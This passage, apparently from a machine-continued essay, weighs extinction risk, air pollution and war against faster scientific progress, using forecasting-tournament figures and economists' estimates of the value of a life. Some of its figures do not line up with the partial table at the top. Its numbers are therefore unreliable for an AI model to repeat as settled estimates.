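| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1 | 11 | Accept up to a 45% extinction risk for 30% growth |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 | 430 | Accept up to 0.28% |

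### Why extinction has its own line

The four rows leave out extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Spread evenly over the years, these become 0.39% and 2.35% for a 30-year period. The expected deaths are 35 million and 212 million, and the expected lost life-years are 1.4 billion and 8.5 billion. With the experts' figure, extinction would nearly equal the four rows combined in the ordinary case. Adding it to the total would obscure the estimates for air pollution and war, which rest on far better evidence.

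These figures include only people alive today. Adding ten future generations of the same size, with each person living 80 years, would multiply the figures by about 21.

Clancy treats extinction separately for a more technical reason. The main model discounts the future by 2% a year to account for the chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict the future. Clancy assumes there that a pause in science doesn't affect this chance. But a disease that ended civilisation would be such a change, and faster science could make it more likely, so Clancy needs a second model without that assumption.

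### False precision

A sceptic could fairly object that this arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. The hazard multiplier of 1.5 is the midpoint of two invented numbers, so careful multiplication can't make the result reliable. The acceptable risk that Growiec and Prettner calculate rises from 0.28% to 16% with a single change to the value of life, and reporting only the first figure would hide that sensitivity.

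The usual reply is that decisions already imply such weights, as with the rejected clean-air programme described earlier. A government that refuses to spend $50 million to cut the risk of human extinction from 1% to 0.9999%, which would save 8,000 lives on average, values each life at less than $6,250. Growiec and Prettner cite a figure of around $50 million for the world's spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

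This reply is right that refusing to calculate doesn't remove the weights, but past decisions reveal them less clearly than it suggests. Jones points out that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That is about $3,400 per person. They paid $1.1 million per life saved if their caution averted a further risk of 0.3%, but $11 million if it averted only 0.03%. We therefore can't infer the value they placed on a life without knowing how much risk they thought their caution would avert. Jones also sees little sign that 4% was the right amount.

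Rough numbers can still settle some decisions. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is", but said it is far above present spending. Suppose the six policies that nuclear experts thought would halve the risk of nuclear war also halved the risk of very large wars, and cost 0.1% of world consumption. They would be worth adopting if the expected loss from such wars were above 0.2%. The central estimate in the rows above is 2.6%, so the policies would still be worth adopting if that estimate were ten times too high.
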